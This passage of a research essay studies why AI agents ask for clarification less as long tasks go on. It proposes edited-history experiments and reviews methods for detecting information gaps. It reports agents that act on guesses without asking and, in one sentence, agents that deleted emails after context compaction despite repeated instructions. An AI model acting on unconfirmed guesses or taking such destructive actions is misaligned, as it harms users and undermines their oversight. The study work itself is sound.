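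Some of the study's arithmetic is also doubtful. It calculates the success rate by raising the average reliability per step, 0.61, to the power of the number of steps. That gives 2% for eight steps, but Mittal projects 42%. The study also reports that accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. Agents rarely recovered from an error, so this average would fall as more runs went wrong, even if the risk of a first error never changed.

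*ProgramDistill* separates two of the measures without an experiment. Its programming tasks require one to eight levels of dependent repairs. From the shallowest to the deepest tasks, the median prompt grew from 47,500 to 107,500 tokens per step, while the average score fell from 83.4% to 23.1%. Most of the growth in context came by level four, but scores kept falling after that, and they also fell with depth among runs with similar context lengths.

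A researcher could study asking the same way, by grouping steps with similar context lengths and comparing the needed-ask probability at step 10 and step 40. This is easy with existing logs once someone has marked the gaps. However, an agent partly determines how long its own context becomes. An agent that reads 100,000 tokens by step 10 has searched far more widely than one that reaches the same length at step 40, and the two runs may differ in other ways too.

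*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) describes a controlled test across 69 families of tasks in running software systems. The test independently varies how clear the user's intention is, how clearly the instructions identify the target and how much damage a mistake could do. It keeps the environment and the safe action fixed. Unclear targets accounted for most of the cases where agents acted on the wrong thing, while signs of possible damage had only a weak effect. The test doesn't vary how far the agent is into the task, but an experimenter could add that as a factor.

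### The same new gap in every run

An experimenter can vary step count, context length and partial progress separately by editing the agent's history. She first records an agent working on the quarterly report, saves its files and context at step 30, and makes several edited copies. In every copy, the next tool result shows that the company has a second ledger, which conflicts with the first over a large refund. Nothing in the folder shows which ledger is authoritative. She runs the agent from each copy for five more steps and records whether it asks for help.

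No copy could have asked about the refund before step 30, so the runs most inclined to ask haven't already dropped out. The answer, the person and the remaining work are also the same in every copy. The two ledgers should agree in half of the copies, so that asking which one to use is unnecessary there. If a change increases asking in both halves, the agent asks more often but hasn't become better at recognising when it needs help.

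Counting only questions would miss differences in what agents do instead of asking. When an agent doesn't act, the safety test with 69 task families records whether it asked for clarification, refused, deferred or gave empty output. The experimenter should also distinguish agents that keep searching from those that pick a ledger, and note whether the final report mentions the choice.

LHAW would be a good starting point because Pu and colleagues run its office tasks in Docker containers, self-contained software environments that an experimenter can save and duplicate. The experimenter would restore the full instructions and create a new information gap in a file, similar to the blockers in HiL-Bench.

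Comparing models of similar skill would also help, because a weak agent may overlook the conflict between the ledgers. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) tested how agents interact with users on underspecified programming tasks. It included Qwen 3 Coder and Claude Sonnet 4 partly because they perform about equally well on fully specified tasks.

### What each cause predicts

The table gives the predictions for five changes to the history. Changes (a) to (d) use the new conflict between ledgers as the gap. Change (e) uses a gap that has been open since early in the run, because repeating something the agent has just read would add little.

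| Change | Dilution | Plan commitment | Self-conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Pad earlier tool results with irrelevant text | Less asking | No change | No change |
| (b) Split the same work into more calls, at equal total length | No change | No change | Less asking |
| (c) Give an agent with a fresh context finished partial work, compared with a fresh agent without it | No change | Less asking | No change |
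| (d) Edit earlier questions into the history | No change | No change | More asking |
| (e) Restate an open gap just before the choice | More asking | More asking only if the agent had mistaken its guess for a fact | Little change |

The gap in (a) is new, so dilution should have an effect there only if the agent's instructions include a hint about asking for help, which the padding could weaken.

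A habit learned in training would be harder to recognise. If the model judges how far along it is from the number of tool results, it would ask less in (b), as self-conditioning also predicts. If it judges from a half-finished document, it would ask less in (c), as plan commitment also predicts. Condition (d) is better at separating this habit from self-conditioning, because earlier questions don't change how far along the run is. If the habit depends only on position, the model would ask just as often, whereas self-conditioning should make it ask more.

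Each of the five changes affects more than one thing. Padding may make a model worse at everything, including noticing that two ledgers disagree. To check this, the experimenter can ask separate copies of the model, with and without padding, whether the ledgers agree. If padding lowers the share that answer correctly, some of the agents in the main test probably stayed silent because they missed the conflict. The experimenter should also pad with ordinary tool output rather than one repeated word, and keep the total short enough to avoid compaction.

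Splitting the work into more steps adds a comment and a call for each new step. To keep the context length equal, the tool results must be shorter, so the agent's own writing makes up more of the context. One way to avoid this is to shorten the agent's comments as well, so that the histories being compared have the same number of tokens from the agent and the same number from its tools.

In (c), finished work can make an answer less valuable as well as make the agent more committed. If the existing table uses the first ledger, an agent that learns the second is correct has to rebuild it. The experimenter can reduce this work by supplying a script that rebuilds the table from either ledger in one step. The agent may also regard files it didn't create as somebody else's work, so the experimenter should tell it in half the copies that it made the files earlier, and in the other half that a colleague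 did. Comparing the fresh agent with the original one wouldn't isolate progress, because the original also has a longer context and a record of its own steps. Showing the model only its recent turns has the same problem.

A question added in (d) needs an answer, and the answer tells the agent that someone is available and willing to help. In a control group, the user should volunteer the same information. If agents with the added question still ask more about the ledgers than the control group does, that is probably because they asked a question earlier rather than because the user was helpful.

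The agent learns from the reminder in (e) that a detail is missing, but it may also infer that the detail matters. Comparing the reminder with a message of the same length that restates a settled fact would show how much the interruption alone changes behavior, but it wouldn't separate the effect of remembering the gap from the effect of thinking it important. If the agent asks more often after the reminder, that is therefore better evidence that it can still respond to the gap than that it had forgotten it.

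### Gaps planted early and late

An agent may ask for help less because it is deep into the run, or because it has already left a particular gap unresolved for a long time. Comparing three groups can separate these explanations. The experimenter could reveal a conflict between ledgers at different points in the run, then count the questions the agent asks in the five steps after the choice begins.

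| Gap appears | Choice begins | Agents that ask (invented figures) |
|---|---|---|
| Step 3 | Step 3 | 30% |
| Step 30 | Step 30 | 25% |
| Step 3 | Step 30 | 10% |

In this example, depth alone lowers the ask rate by 5 percentage points, from 30% to 25%. Leaving the gap open for 27 steps lowers it by another 15 points, to 10%. Dilution of the early doubt could explain the 15-point fall but not the 5-point one.

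In the last group, the experimenter has to script steps 3 to 29 so that no agent asks, which avoids selection. But the script also gives the agent 27 examples of carrying on with a known gap, and the agent may build a table from one of the ledgers during those steps. A fall in asking could therefore come from self-conditioning or plan commitment as well as dilution.

A researcher can largely remove the effect of commitment, meaning the agent's unwillingness to redo work, by choosing a gap in the agent's information that affects only later work. For example, the agent might discover at step 3 that two managers have the same name, but not need to send the report until step 35. Nothing it does before then depends on which manager is right. If it still asks much less about this old gap than about a new one, commitment is unlikely to be the reason.

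### How many runs the probe needs

Suppose an experimenter wants to detect a fall in asking from 30% to 20%. She accepts a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none, in either direction, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. The usual formula for the number of runs in each condition is

n = (1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and m is their average. With 0.30, 0.20 and 0.25, n is about 293. With only 100 runs in each condition, the number of unscripted sessions that Gulati and colleagues ran per model, the chance of detecting the fall would be about 37%.

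One baseline and five changed conditions would take 1,758 runs per model, not counting the extra control groups. Testing each of the five differences at the 1% significance level instead of 5%, to guard against chance findings, raises this to about 437 runs per condition, or 2,622 in total. Detecting a smaller effect, such as a fall from 30% to 25%, requires about 1,250 runs per condition.

She can save runs by crossing the factors, so that each history has few or many calls, a short or long context, and little or much finished work. With about 74 runs in each of the eight combinations, each comparison uses all 592 runs, nearly 300 on each side. Some combinations need artificial histories, such as 30 steps on a different job followed by a report that has barely begun. To test whether one factor changes the effect of another, such as whether context length matters more after many calls, she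 would need about four times as many runs in total to detect a difference of the same size.

Repeated runs on the same task also provide less information than runs on different tasks. With ten runs per task and a correlation of 0.1 between runs on the same task, about 557 runs would be needed instead of the 293. Using every task in every condition removes much of this loss, because differences between tasks then cancel out.

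The total token use is manageable because each copy continues for only five steps. Rereading a context that starts at 30,000 tokens takes about 160,000 tokens over those steps, or about 281 million for 1,758 runs. Ten average attempts at the tasks in *SWE-Marathon* use roughly the same number.

### A separate agent to look for gaps

Changing how an agent works can also provide evidence about why it doesn't ask for help. In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) had one agent detect missing information and another write the code. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a summary for programmers, describes the first agent as monitoring the history of the run for gaps while the second edits files.

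Edwards and Schuster tested the two-agent arrangement on an underspecified version of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the OpenHands agent program, the pair of agents solved 69.40% of the tasks, while a single agent solved 61.20%. If they ran all 500 problems, the difference is 41 problems and is unlikely to be due to chance. The pair of agents came close to the success rate of agents with complete instructions, and asked few questions on simple tasks and more on complex ones. Another version of the *Ask or Assume?* abstract extends the finding to open-weight models but gives no separate figure for them.

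Each proposed cause could explain the improvement. The detecting agent has its own instructions to look for gaps, so a long coding history may dilute them less. It hasn't written any code, so it has no work to protect. Its earlier steps consist of checks for missing information, so imitating them would mean continuing to check. The improvement could also come from giving the model only one thing to attend to, which could help as much at step 1 as at step 40.

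The result might not involve depth at all, because the instructions lacked information from the start. A detector that ran only once, before any coding, might have found most of the gaps. A researcher could test this by comparing a detector that runs only at the first step, one that runs throughout and one that starts at step 20. If the third finds gaps that the coding agent had been ignoring, the researcher could then label the coding history as the detector's own work. A fall in questions after relabeling would suggest commitment or imitation, since the detector's instructions and the text of the history would be the same.

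Adding a separate detector doesn't ensure that an agent notices missing information. *CONTRA* (2026), which presents a competing method, reports that Edwards and Schuster's approach often misses necessary questions because it still relies on the model to decide whether to ask. With at most five questions per task, CONTRA scored higher on a measure that rewards asking necessary questions and avoiding unnecessary ones, for agents built on each of the four models tested. The comparison comes from CONTRA's own developers, but it used newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5. Agents therefore probably fail to ask in some cases because the model wouldn't recognise the missing information at any point in the task.

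Scale AI, which published HiL-Bench, points out that asking for help now depends on the whole agent system, not only the model. The probe therefore needs to keep the program around the model identical in every condition. An effect found with one program might disappear in another that assigns a second agent to look for gaps.

### Rating a question against every action

In *Knowing When to Ask*, Gao, Kang and colleagues (2026) had agents explicitly consider asking for help at every decision. Their method, Action-Rating, has the agent rate asking and each available action on the same scale, then ask if asking gets the highest rating. They tested it with nine models on customs classification, where an agent works down a tree of 30,000 categories to find a product's code. A wrong turn near the top makes every later choice wrong.

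A question is mandatory if the agent rates every branch poorly, and opportunistic if it favours one branch but rates asking higher. As agents shifted from mandatory to opportunistic questions, the share of questions followed by a correct next step rose from 50% to 74%. Accuracy on full ten-digit codes improved by up to 16.2 percentage points, though Gao and colleagues treat this as an upper limit because they controlled the quality of the answers.

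The rise from 50% to 74% could occur without the questions becoming more useful. Suppose an agent's favourite branch is correct 70% of the time, while an agent with no favourite picks correctly 20% of the time. Even if nobody answered, 70% of opportunistic questions and 20% of mandatory ones would come before a correct step. Gao and colleagues found that the overall pattern persisted when they made the answers worse, although accuracy fell by 18.8%. They take this as evidence that knowing where to ask is separate from getting good help. But the pattern would also persist if the measure partly reflected how good the agent's favourite branch already was. Comparing the next step with and without an answer would show whether the questions became more useful.

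Action-Rating should help most if an agent stops asking because it no longer considers the option. The method has the agent rate asking at every decision, so its record includes ratings for questions even when it asks none. This could counter both dilution and self-conditioning. It would do less for an agent that knows about a gap but is reluctant to disturb its work, since that agent can rate asking low every time. The published results fit dilution and self-conditioning somewhat better than reluctance, but they compare methods and models, not earlier and later steps. Choosing a customs code also takes only a few levels of decisions, far fewer than a report or a programming job.

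The ratings could make the probe more sensitive. A log of actions shows only whether the agent asked, but the gap between its ratings for asking and for the best alternative might shrink gradually over 20 steps before its behavior changes. *Knowing When to Ask*, a co-author's explanation of the method, stresses that this lets researchers study where an agent asks as well as how often. But making an agent rate the option may itself stop the decline in asking, so the experimenter would also need a group without ratings.

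### Reminders and scheduled check-ins

A reminder repeats something already in the context, such as the instruction that the agent may ask. A check-in stops the agent at a set point and has it list what nobody has confirmed. If the agent has lost track of the ask tool, a short reminder should be enough. If it is imitating a record that contains no questions, a check-in that ends in a real question may help for longer, because it adds an example of asking to that record.

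Repeating general instructions may not be enough. Repeating an instruction did not stop some agents from deleting emails after compaction. In Serval's ledger test, the model made mistakes recognising repeated codes within 25 steps in every run, even when the rules appeared before each entry. Listing the codes it had already seen partly reduced these mistakes, so a reminder that names the missing information may work better than a general one such as "ask if anything is unclear". However, the test concerned memory for codes, and an agent can remember that information is missing without asking for it.

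A reminder can make an agent ask more without making it better at deciding when to ask. *Asking Earns Nothing* (2026) tested seven models on pairs of cases, one where they should act and one where they should ask. Adding a line to the prompt that encouraged action made the models act more in both cases and left their overall judgment about the same. It also raised their scores on the official benchmark, which doesn't reward asking, by 13.5 to 23.5 points. A line encouraging the opposite improved their judgment but lowered the official score in three of four categories.

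The probe's runs without a gap, where the ledgers agree, show whether a reminder also increases unnecessary questions. Suppose a reminder raises asking from 20% to 45% when the ledgers disagree, and from 5% to 30% when they agree. The agent misses fewer necessary questions but asks more unnecessary ones, so its average rate of right choices across the two cases stays at 57.5%. If unnecessary questions had stayed at 5%, the average would have risen to 70%.

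An experimenter could also test the reminder's timing by giving the same reminder at step 3 and at step 30, with an equally new gap each time. If the reminder raises asking by 20 points at both steps, it encourages asking in general and doesn't explain why agents ask less later. A larger effect at step 30 would suggest that depth had weakened something the reminder restores.

Scheduled check-ins can also come too late. If an agent stops every ten steps and a gap in its information appears at a random moment, about five steps pass on average before the next check-in, and the agent may build on a guess in the meantime. To limit interruptions, the agent could list its unconfirmed assumptions privately and contact the person only if an answer would change the remaining work. An additional check before it sends or deletes anything would catch guesses that are hard to undo.
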